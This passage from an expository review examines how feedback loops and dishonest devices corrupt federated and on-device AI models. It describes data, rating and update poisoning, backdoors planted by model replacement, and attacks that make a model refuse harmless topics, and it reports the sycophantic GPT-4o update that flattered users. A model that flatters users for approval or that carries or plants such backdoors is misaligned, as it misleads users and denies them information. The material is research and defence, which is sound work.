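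*PROFL* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) aims for the best point instead. Each device compares recent models with the data that followed them, estimates how the model affects the data, and accounts for that effect in its next update. The paper proves that the central model gets close to the best point, within a margin that depends on sampling error, corrupted data and the amount of local training between rounds. Instead of convexity, the proof requires only a weaker condition, which rules out places where the loss is flat but not at its lowest.

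They tested the method on Adult, a set of census records, with simulated reactions to the model. They scored each method on the data that its final model produced:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Federated averaging on the original data | 36.7% |
| Federated averaging on data shifted once by the initial model | 45.6% |
| The method of Jin and colleagues | 54.7% |
| ProFL | 60.8% |

The task has only two possible answers, so both models that ignored continuing reactions did worse than a coin flip.

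ProFL would be hard to use on a keyboard because estimating how the model changes the data takes at least as many past models as the model has weights, and Gboard's models have up to 10 million weights. The best model may not be desirable either, since in the video example it influences people more than the stable one does.

In *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider training in two layers. The upper layer might choose a starting model, which the lower layer then adapts to the devices' data. Either layer can shift the data, so each has its own sensitivity, which measures how strongly the data respond to it. With smooth, strongly convex losses, they prove that exact retraining settles when a combination of the two sensitivities, each averaged across the fleet, is low enough.

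The experiments fit this pattern. In a synthetic regression task with ten devices, retraining settled when both sensitivities were 1 or less, and kept oscillating when they were 10. On Amazon reviews spread over 20 devices, a less resource-intensive method diverged at a sensitivity of 10, with accuracy near chance. Allowing for the reactions also improved the accuracy of a small neural network trained on handwritten digits, a type of model the theory doesn't cover, although this test used low sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.05.

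In all three papers, the researchers chose how strongly the simulated data would react to the model. Zheng and colleagues say they used synthetic shifts because real datasets with this kind of feedback are lacking. The experiments therefore show what happens at a given sensitivity, but not how sensitive real keyboard users or shoppers are.

Taobao's 2026 test of its on-device search model is better evidence that such influence exists. The model raised both clicks and payments, and most of its training samples come from purchase and search logs, so it learns partly from behaviour that a model like it can change. But one comparison of two systems isn't enough to measure the sensitivity, which depends on how behaviour keeps changing as the model changes.

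### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-documented real case involves a cloud model rather than on-device models. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

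Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user reactions. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same kind of signal used to train it.

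OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. About 500 million people used the service each week. Because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company could restore the previous version for everyone in about 24 hours.

This is only a partial example of feedback-induced drift, because it involved one release rather than repeated rounds of retraining, and OpenAI presents no evidence that the update changed what users wanted. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, so its account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. Still, feedback from honest users probably helped make the model worse, and users who tried the update before release rated it well.

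### Influence that users want

A useful tool should change behaviour, so a model's influence on its users is not always harmful drift. People install a spelling corrector to make fewer mistakes in their messages, and a driver may be glad that an app suggested a quieter road.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a deployed model to reduce its loss. It can learn, by fitting people's current behaviour better, or steer, by moving their behaviour to where the loss is lower. Steering isn't always bad, since a spelling corrector also steers people.

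It matters more whether success can be judged by a standard that the model can't shift. Spelling can be checked against a dictionary, and a route can be judged by its journey time. A suggested phrase or a flattering answer has no such standard, and a company that counts only uses or thumbs-up ratings is relying on behaviour that the model helped to produce. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should catch answers that please people at first but disappoint them later, though long use of a product can also change what satisfies people.

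A keyboard's influence on its users is easier to defend if they can see that it is promoting a phrase, can easily turn the suggestions off, and keep them on. It is harder to defend if they drop the phrase as soon as the suggestions stop, because they were probably just accepting whatever was quickest to type. Continued use doesn't prove that they prefer the phrase, though, since a habit can outlast the suggestions that created it.

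A model's influence can damage the training data even when users welcome it. If a spelling corrector works well, a common mistake almost disappears from the finished messages that phones send back. A central model retrained only on those messages sees few examples of the mistake and may get worse at correcting it. Recording what people typed before each correction would preserve those examples. To learn what people would have typed if the keyboard had never suggested anything, the company would still need data from phones with suggestions turned off.

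## Poisoned samples, ratings and execution results

The third premise is that dishonest devices are too few to matter. The simplest attacks need no access to a model's weights. The attacker uses a device normally but gives it false material, such as a wrong correction, a dishonest rating or a made-up report of how a task went, which the device passes on to the server. Attackers who alter the parameter update itself can plant a backdoor more directly, but they need control over the device's software.

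### Poisoning depends on intent

Data poisoning deliberately corrupts the data a device reports, such as samples, labels, ratings or results, rather than its parameter updates. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks ranging from flipped labels, which make a model worse overall, to backdoors. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, while the model performs normally on other inputs.

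Suppose a phone assistant says that a café closes at six, and three users correct this to four. The first mistakenly read the sign on the shop next door. The second only goes on Sundays, when the café does close at four. The third owns a rival café and wants to keep customers away. Only the rival is poisoning the data, but the server receives the same correction from all three.

Collecting more returns helps with careless users because their mistakes tend to scatter. A hundred people who misread signs will probably report many different closing times. More returns don't help separate the rival's accounts from Sunday customers, because a hundred of either will all report four o'clock. The Sunday customers' correction is useful, since the central model doesn't know about the shorter hours.

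Coordination doesn't prove bad intent either. Customers who urge one another to post sincere reviews are organised but honest. The trolls who targeted Microsoft's chatbot Tay were also real users sending real messages, and only their purpose made it an attack. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut Tay down after only 16 hours online because its interactions with these users had led it to post offensive tweets.

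Intent does make one practical difference. When a company introduces a new check, attackers look for a way around it, while careless users keep making the same kinds of mistakes.

### Attacks through ratings and corrections

OpenAI's sycophantic update showed that even honest ratings can help make a model worse. Research on dishonest ratings has found that attackers need less and less access to succeed.

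Annotators compare a chatbot's answers for a company, and their choices train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers in a second stage of training. An early study, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), simulated annotators who added a secret trigger word to some prompts and marked the more harmful answer as the better one. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons, about 200, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The attackers had to corrupt about 5% before the backdoor reached the final chatbot, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The second stage gave some protection because the attackers could neither write nor label the answers the chatbot produced during it.

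*FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) examines how ordinary users of code assistants could poison them. Programmers accept, reject or rewrite an assistant's suggestions, and some companies use these reactions to improve the assistant. Rewriting gives an attacker more control than rating, because the rewritten code can itself become training data. Sun and colleagues built a code-completion system that trains continually on such feedback. A small number of crafted samples made it suggest code with security flaws, advertisements and malicious software libraries. They also attacked a system that showed its model past corrections as examples instead of retraining it on the feedback. The existing defences they examined were ineffective.

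Sun and colleagues point out that regular updates also help the attacker, who can check each new version to see whether the last attempt worked and then try again. This is even easier when the model runs on the attacker's own phone, because the company may never see the test queries.

*LLM Hypnosis*, by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT (2025), studies an attacker with even less power, who can write prompts and give a thumbs up or down but can't write or edit the model's answers. The attacker's prompts lead the model to produce a false statement some of the time, and the attacker upvotes it when it appears. After training on these votes, the model becomes more likely to make the same statement when other people ask about the subject.

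The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the team cross-checked the results on the similarly sized Qwen 2.5-7B. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. Some of the false claims described an invented animal as real. The untouched model chose such a claim over a correct statement 5% of the time. After the attack, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the type of prompt. When an attacker could write directly into the training data, the rate reached 97%.

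The attack hardly changed the model's general ability. Its score on a short test covering many academic subjects went from 63.2% to 62.9% when the attacker had direct access to the data, and stayed around 60% when the attacker could use only prompts and votes. A company that checked only general performance before a release would not notice the attack.

The attack worked much better on some targets than on others. For false financial news, the model chose the false claim 81% of the time, up from 34%. When the attackers promoted an insecure way of connecting to websites, the model used it in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. But when asked an open question about the invented animal, the model almost always went back to its original answer. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false description only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier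 to make a model favour something it already does, such as writing insecure code, than to make it learn a new concept that contradicts what it has already learned.

The training method also mattered. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the false claim appeared in 11% of the two-option tests and 5% of the open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable, but 11% is far below the 51% with KTO. They simulated the feedback rather than attacking a commercial service, which might filter votes before using them. The study shows that votes alone can change what a model presents as fact, but it does not measure how often this would work in practice.

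Some on-device designs would give an attacker about as much control as the attacker had in the MIT study. In LSRP, a phone labels the cloud model's guidelines "prefer" or "reject", so someone who falsified those labels would control the request and the label but not the guidelines.

### Number against share

A large fleet's size protects it from a few bad returns only if the millions of good ones dilute their effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether this dilution happens in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through its data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

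The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. They planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The backdoor's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Hillel and colleagues saw something similar with ratings. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

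One likely reason is that the clean data doesn't contain the trigger. If a phrase appears only in the attacker's documents, the attacker supplies every example of what should follow it, however much other text the model is trained on. For ratings, Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't counteract the planted claim because it concerns other subjects.

The café's closing time is different because honest customers keep reporting the correct one. The attackers' share of the returns about that café should therefore matter, even if their share of all returns doesn't. Neither study tested whether correct reports dilute false ones in this way. Dilution should protect popular subjects better than obscure ones, where a few attackers could easily outnumber the honest users.

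Adding clean data can make poisoning stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. The lists contained no German words, so this is a form of the subliminal learning that gave models a preference for owls.

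They attribute this to the contrast with the ordinary lists. When every example mentions Michael, the model has no basis for learning whether the name matters. Once it also trains on similar lists without the name, the name becomes the best predictor of whatever sets the poisoned lists apart. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect without subliminal learning, in models trained on outdated bird names and in a small image classifier. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. But a server that tested a suspicious batch by training on it alone might find it harmless, then activate the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data.

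These results apply only partly to a model that a company keeps updating. In the closest test, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. The number of poisoned samples again mattered most, and it made little difference whether they appeared in every batch or every fifth batch. Attackers might therefore lose little effect by spreading their poisoned samples thinly. However, the experiment lasted only 300 training steps and did not feed the model's own output back into training.

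The 250 documents shouldn't be taken as a general threshold either. They averaged 1,680 words and word fragments each, far more than a rating or a corrected sentence. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 250-document study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

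More complex behaviours seem to need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors in models that act as agents. When 0.01% or less of the training data was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the final stage of training. Both poisoning rates tested in that range were higher than the 0.00016% that was enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish.

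A small share of poisoned samples is weak evidence of safety. If a company collects 10 million samples a month, 250 samples are only 0.0025% of the total, and one person could send that many by submitting about eight a day. Attackers can also open many accounts, so there may be far fewer attackers than there appear to be dishonest devices.

### How a planted claim could sustain itself

In the cases above, attackers supply all the poisoned data, but in a feedback loop honest devices can add more by repeating what the central model has learned from it.

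Suppose attackers supply 1% of all returns about the café and always give the false closing time. The other 99% come from honest devices, whose assistants write closing times into messages and calendar entries. They give the false time at the central model's current rate, q, and their users don't notice. The false time then makes up 0.01 + 0.99q of the returned data. If the next model reproduces 90% of that rate:

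next q = 0.9 × (0.01 + 0.99q)

Starting from zero, q reaches 0.9% after one round, 3.6% after five and 7.4% after 20. It settles at about 8.3%, roughly nine times what it would be if honest devices never repeated the claim. At that point, about eight in nine of the false returns come from honest devices, so a server that penalized every device that sent one would mostly penalize honest users.

If the attackers leave, q falls by a tenth each round. It takes about 20 rounds to drop from 8.3% to 1%, or about 20 months for a company that retrains monthly.

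The outcome depends heavily on how much of the claim each new model reproduces:

| Share of the rate reproduced | q after 5 rounds | q after 20 rounds | q settles at | Loss per round once attackers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | half |
| 90% | 3.6% | 7.4% | 8.3% | a tenth |
| 99% | 4.8% | 16.5% | 50% | a hundredth |
| 100% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 100% | none |

With perfect reproduction, poisoning 1% of the returns would eventually make the central model give the false time in every answer, and the claim would never fade.

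These figures are calculated from a model that assumes the reproduction rate stays the same in every round and no honest user reports the real closing time. If half of the honest returns came from people who had read the sign, q would settle at only 1.6% with 90% reproduction. Fresh natural data limits planted errors in the same way it limits accidental ones.

### Experiments over several rounds

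Experiments suggest that reproduction can be either far weaker or far stronger than the illustration assumes. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then trained each generation on the previous one's answers for five generations. The attackers took no part after the start. With ordinary poisoning, the attack's success dropped sharply after the first generation.

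The planted content faded because few people asked about it. In each of the four query comparisons that Liang and colleagues report, at most 0.24% of queries concerned the poisoned subjects. In all but one of their tests of ordinary poisoning, fewer than 0.5% of the poisoned model's answers contained the planted content, so the next generation's training data included very little of it. A false claim about one café would probably fade too, unless attackers kept sending it.

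Poison designed to spread behaved very differently. Liang and colleagues put the planted text in otherwise normal answers on unrelated subjects, so the model learned to add it almost anywhere. They poisoned only 2% of the training data, but in many tests more than half of the model's answers contained the planted text. The attack remained effective through all five generations and sometimes grew stronger. In the illustration, the model would be reproducing the poison at well over 100% of its rate in the data. Users may notice such an attack more easily, since an answer about travel might include an insult to a politician.

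Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a planted behaviour either. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), clean fine-tuning of a poisoned reasoning model reduced the attack's success only from 81% to 80%. In another model, two passes of preference training lowered it from 60% to 56% and then to 51%, close to the illustration's loss of a tenth per round, but also cut the model's score on a mathematics test from 64% to 51%. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in the half-trained model weakened only slowly over at least 1,700 further steps on clean data, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it.

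In *Layer of Truth* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters learned from poisoned text to say, falsely, that the atomic number of helium is 4, and explained that helium has four protons. As the study's models continued to train on poisoned text, their writing became repetitive and incoherent, but they kept giving the false answers.

Ratings can also push a model further off course in each round. When users rate honestly, they choose the outputs they like best, and the next model trains on those. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that this process maximises how much users are expected to like the model's output. This is a rare formal result in favour of the virtuous cycle, but it assumes that the choices reflect what users want.

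Wei and Zhang (2025) added dishonest users to this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*. They imagine a company that hires people to choose bad outputs on a competitor's service. In their simulation, an image generator produced 50,000 small pictures per round, and a model of users' preferences selected 25,000 of them to train the next version. The simulated users ranked ten categories of picture, with aeroplanes first, cars second, and horses, ships and trucks at the bottom.

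With honest choices, the generator made more and more aeroplanes. The attackers then reversed 20% of the comparisons used to learn the preferences, picking the ones that would do the most damage. After one round, the average picture scored between 5.5 and 5.6 on a ten-point scale of user preference, compared with 6.4 without the attack. The score kept falling in later rounds, and the generator came to produce mostly the categories that users liked least. When the attackers reversed 20% of the comparisons at random, the damage was smaller and varied from run to run, so the share of dishonest ratings alone doesn't determine the harm.

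Wei and Zhang also prove that the model still moves toward what honest users want if the outputs attackers favour tend to be ones that honest users like too. That guarantee is lost if the attackers' preferences conflict with those of honest users. The result depends on what people choose, not why, so it applies equally to an honest minority with unusual tastes.

Adding natural pictures helped only partly, because it pulled the generator back toward the original mix of categories but not toward the ones that users preferred. Natural data can correct a model's picture of the world but may not reflect which outputs people want, so it is a weaker remedy for poisoned ratings than for a false closing time. Wei and Zhang warn that filtering out unusual ratings may also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups.

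## Poisoned parameter updates

When an attacker only feeds false data to a phone, the company's training code still turns that data into an update, which limits what the update can contain. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no false data can make the code produce a slope of 50. An attacker who has taken over the phone's software can send 50 anyway by corrupting the parameter update directly, which is called model poisoning.

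### What one sender can do to an average

In a simple example, ten devices each report how far one weight should move. Eight send accurate updates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The other two send poisoned updates of −9. The average of all ten is −1.0, so the weight moves 1.0 in the wrong direction.

One attacker would have been enough. If the tenth device had honestly reported 1.0, the ninth could have produced the same average by sending −19. In general, if n devices take part and the others' reports add up to S, a single sender can set the average to any value T by reporting:

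nT − S

Even in a large fleet, a single device can shift the average by any amount, because plain averaging doesn't limit the size of a report. In a round with 1,000 devices, one device can shift the average by 2 by sending a report that is off by 2,000.

Federated averaging also gives more weight to devices with more data, and the server relies on each device to report how much it has. If nine devices hold 100 examples each and a tenth falsely reports 9,100, the tenth device's update gets 91% of the weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences, weights all devices equally to rule this out.

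A server that can read the individual reports could detect −9 among values near 1, and a rule such as the median would largely remove its effect. With secure aggregation, the server can read only the total, −10.

Attackers can also send values within the range that honest devices report. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "mimic" attack in which dishonest devices copy one honest device's update. If the two attackers copied the report of 1.2, the average would be 1.04 instead of 1.0. The bias is small, but the server can't detect it by looking for false values, because 1.2 is also an honest device's report.

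### Sabotage and backdoors

Some attackers try to make the central model worse at everything, which is called an untargeted attack. Others try to plant a backdoor while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Ordinary accuracy tests are much better at catching untargeted attacks than backdoors.

Suppose a company tests each new keyboard model on 10,000 sentences. Sabotage that lowers accuracy by five percentage points adds about 500 mistakes. If a backdoor is triggered by a phrase that occurs in one sentence out of 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that the phrase won't appear in the test.

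Mild sabotage can still escape notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model could have reached 85% accuracy may see 80% and assume the model can do no better. Comparing each model with the previous one would reveal a sudden drop, but not an attack that began before the model became accurate. If the attack stops, training with honest updates slowly repairs the damage, according to *SoK*, a 2024 survey of on-device security by Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues.

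An ordinary input can trigger a backdoor. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the example of an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. To fool an untouched model, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards, but if the central model has a backdoor, every car that receives the model misreads the unaltered advertisement.

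### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced model poisoning as a threat to federated learning. They first tried training one device on backdoor examples, but this failed because averaging cancelled most of that device's contribution and the rest soon faded from the central model.

Model replacement exploits the lack of a limit on the size of an update. The attacker trains a model that does the normal task well but also contains a backdoor, then scales up its difference from the central model to offset the dilution from averaging. After averaging, the central model is close to the attacker's. The method works best late in training, when updates from other devices largely cancel out.

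"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested a backdoor attack on a model that predicts the next word, with 83,293 Reddit users standing in for devices and 100 of them taking part in each round. The model had 10 million parameters, as many as the largest model that Gboard's new system has trained. The backdoor made the model complete a sentence chosen by the attacker with a chosen word, such as a brand name. After one attacker took part in one round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, and the model's ordinary accuracy did not change.

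The backdoor then faded, but attackers with several devices could renew it whenever the server selected one of those devices. Attackers needed to control only 0.01% of the devices, or about eight, to achieve an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Attackers who could poison only data needed far more devices for a similar effect. The paper gives the number as 400 in its introduction but as 2.5%, or about 2,000, in its results.

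### How long a backdoor lasts

Updates from honest devices can erase a backdoor by accident. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neurotoxin* that each of these updates may change a weight the backdoor depends on, so the backdoor's chance of survival falls with each round. They made a backdoor last longer by confining it to weights that honest devices rarely change.

In one test on a next-word model, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds, and the backdoor stopped working after 24. A more durable version stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and still worked occasionally after 170.

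For the same reason, the choice of trigger affects how long a backdoor lasts. In the model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, 94% of the weights represented individual words, and each device updated only the words in its own data. Backdoors triggered by common phrases therefore tended to fade sooner than those triggered by rare ones. Even a weak backdoor, triggered by the words "like driving", remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

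Measured backdoor lifetimes vary widely between experiments, so a company can't assume that a backdoor will be gone after any particular number of rounds. In one comparison in *SDBA* (2024), which attacked small language models, an ordinary backdoor had a success rate above 50% for 355 rounds, the Neurotoxin version for 391 and a newer design for 565. The ordinary backdoor lasted about 30 times as long as it did in the separate Neurotoxin test. For image models, *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) reports success rates 120 rounds after a one-time attack that range from 0.95% for an older method on traffic signs to 99.52% for a newer one on handwritten digits.

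Results vary partly because researchers set up the attack differently. Dao and colleagues found that how long poisoned updates persist depends heavily on whether the malicious devices all train on the same data, a factor earlier studies had largely ignored.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a dishonest server that plants an advertising backdoor in a question-answering model. The backdoor responded to a meaning rather than a rare word, and further training on honest devices gradually suppressed it. This fits the explanation that honest data overwrites backdoors whose triggers overlap with it.

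How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the time between rounds. A backdoor that persists for 67 rounds stays in the model for more than two months if the server runs one round a day, but for less than three days if it runs one an hour. A phone that downloads the model during that time and then misses later updates keeps the backdoor longer.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Most of these experiments used small models. But in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) attacked a 7-billion-parameter language model, Llama 2, and made it refuse harmless questions about a chosen subject. Such an attack could deny people information while looking like excessive caution.

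The simulation had ten devices, all of which took part in each of 30 rounds. Every device returned a LoRA update, a small set of added weights trained in place of the model's full weights. Each honest device had 500 examples of instructions and answers, 3% of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Each malicious device had 500 examples designed to teach the model to refuse questions about the target.

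With one malicious device out of ten, the model refused 58.75% of questions about the targets on average when the attacker poisoned only the data. When the attacker also changed the training objective, which makes it model poisoning, the figure was 66.25%. The targets were men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. With two malicious devices and the Democratic Party as the target, the results were:

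| Attack | Refusals on the target | Refusals on other topics | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.23 | 95 |
| Poisoned data | 95% | 13% | 4.20 | 92.5 |
| Poisoned updates | 98% | 2% | 4.18 | 90 |

A company that looked only at the helpfulness score would see almost no change. The safety score fell by up to five points, which might prompt a closer look, but that score measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, so it would not reveal that the model had started refusing harmless ones.

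Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusals are easy to plant because the model already knows how to refuse. They measure the size of a change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's answers have the same probabilities as before and grows as they move apart. To raise the probability of some kind of answer from p to α, the smallest possible change is:

α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p))

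If the model refuses a question 1% of the time, raising that to 95% takes a change of about 4.2 nats, measured by KL divergence. If the attacker wants a particular false answer that the model gives one time in a million, reaching 95% takes about 12.9 nats. Changing how the answers are worded adds to these figures. This agrees with the earlier finding on dishonest ratings that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does.

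Further training weakened the refusals but did not eliminate them. In a separate test without federated learning, a poisoned model refused about 90% of questions on the targets. After long training on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket, it still refused 19% to 27% of those questions.

The federated experiment used ten devices, so it resembles ten hospitals training a model together more than a fleet of phones. One malicious participant made up 10% of the total and took part in every round. Poisoned data did nearly as well as poisoned updates, probably because this setup left little honest training to dilute it. The paper also reports results for a malicious share of 1%, but doesn't explain how that works with ten devices.

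### How many devices an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that much of the research on poisoning assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. Earlier papers typically assume that attackers control 20 to 50% of devices. For Gboard, a keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% of devices a realistic upper limit for attackers who poison data and 0.01% for those who poison updates, because the second group has to break into the phone's software.

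These limits come from surveys of the field and discussions with experts, not from a count of compromised phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they had unusual knowledge of large fleets of devices but also a stake in the answer.

Their own experiments show that such small shares can do harm. With plain averaging, poisoned updates from 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%. They still call plain averaging highly robust, partly because earlier work had claimed that a single malicious device could stop a model from learning at all. Simple limits on each device's influence prevented most of the damage.

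More importantly, Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only sabotage. They consider 0.01% a realistic share for poisoned updates, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues achieved a 50% success rate with a backdoor at that same share. Even if Shejwalkar and colleagues are right about the numbers, a tiny share of dishonest devices can matter.

**Cost and selection.** Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker who buys phones would pay about $25 for each. Large fleets also select only a few devices per round, so most of the attacker's phones are idle at any time. If a share p of the fleet is malicious and the server picks n devices at random, the chance of picking at least one malicious device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a billion phones and 100 devices per round:

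| Malicious share | Phones | Cost of the phones | Chance of at least one in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | $25 million | 10% |
| 3% | 30 million | $750 million | 95% |
| 20% | 200 million | $5 billion | almost 100% |

The attacker would also have to break into the phones, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with that much access could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords. That is a good reason to doubt that ordinary criminals would attempt the attack, but a weaker reason to doubt that a government would, if it wanted to influence what a keyboard suggests.

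Random selection makes steady sabotage difficult, but a backdoor needs only occasional access. An attacker with 0.01% of the devices is selected about once every 100 rounds. If each selection planted a backdoor, it would be active about 10% of the time if it lasted 11 rounds and about half the time if it lasted 67. These estimates are high, because the backdoors with those lifetimes took at least 40 rounds to plant. The calculation also shows why results depend on how researchers schedule the attack. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) tests both attackers who are present in every round and attackers who act only when the server selects them. In a large fleet, only the second kind is plausible for an attacker with few resources.

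**Attestation.** The price of $25 applies only if every malicious device has to be a real phone. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants, and Wingarz and colleagues consider federated learning inherently vulnerable to this. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the company already prevents such attacks through attestation, in which a device proves that it is genuine and runs approved software. They say a company that can't keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before it uses federated learning. Their advice is sensible, but their estimate depends on a defence they didn't test.

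Approved code can train on false data even with attestation. Gboard's new system trains on Google's servers, so a phone has no update to falsify, and data poisoning is the main threat from devices.

**Small fleets.** A 0.01% limit on the share of compromised machines is of little use in a fleet of 2,000, where a single machine is 0.05%. For groups of up to 100 banks or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that an attack is less likely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. But if one member is compromised, it takes part in every round.

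Some designs described earlier serve unusual users better by building separate models for groups of similar devices, or by averaging each module only across the devices that use it. These designs also make those users cheaper to attack, because fewer devices contribute to each model or module, even in a large fleet. If 20,000 phones train the model for a regional dialect, an attacker could make up 10% of them with 2,000 phones, which would cost $50,000.

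**Compromised apps.** An attacker who corrupts a popular app, or a software component that many apps include, could reach millions of phones without buying any. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention this route but consider it expensive. They find it more plausible that an insider at the app's maker could compromise more than 10% of devices, but note that the insider could probably control the server too. That would be more dangerous for users, but it falls outside the scope of research on dishonest devices, since no aggregation rule helps if the attacker runs the server.

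Later work has adopted some of these criticisms but still assumes that attackers control a larger share of devices. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are naturally hard to poison. About 40% used only simple attacks. In their own experiments, however, attackers control 20% of the devices by default, to keep the results comparable with earlier ones. Dao and colleagues still give attackers 10% of the devices, though they select devices at random for most of their tests, as a real server would. They also found that one published attack became much weaker once they corrected an error in its code.

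The smallest malicious share in the refusal experiments is 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for poisoned updates. Those experiments therefore don't show whether a malicious 0.01% of a large fleet could plant a lasting refusal in a modern language model. The closest evidence is still the 2018 test on a word predictor with 10 million parameters.

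## Aggregation rules that limit the influence of a few devices

A single device can move a plain average by any amount. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a few extreme updates can shift the result. These rules work well when honest devices send similar updates, but when data differs across devices, they also suppress honest devices whose updates are unlike the rest. This is a problem for the fourth premise, that the server can tell bad contributions from good but unusual ones.

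### Five rules applied to ten devices

In the earlier example, eight honest devices reported changes between 0.8 and 1.2 for one weight, and two attackers reported −9. The plain average was −1.0, when it should have been 1.0.

With the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the reports for each weight separately and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of reports is even. Here the middle two are 0.9 and 1.0, so the weight moves by 0.95. The attackers would get the same result if they reported −9,000. The rule requires most reports to be honest, and it assumes that honest reports cluster around the right answer.

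The trimmed mean also handles each weight separately. The server drops a fixed number of reports from each end and averages the rest. Dropping two from each end removes both attackers' reports and two honest ones, and the remaining six average 0.95. The method requires guessing the number of attackers in advance. If the server drops only one report from each end, one −9 remains and the average is about −0.28.

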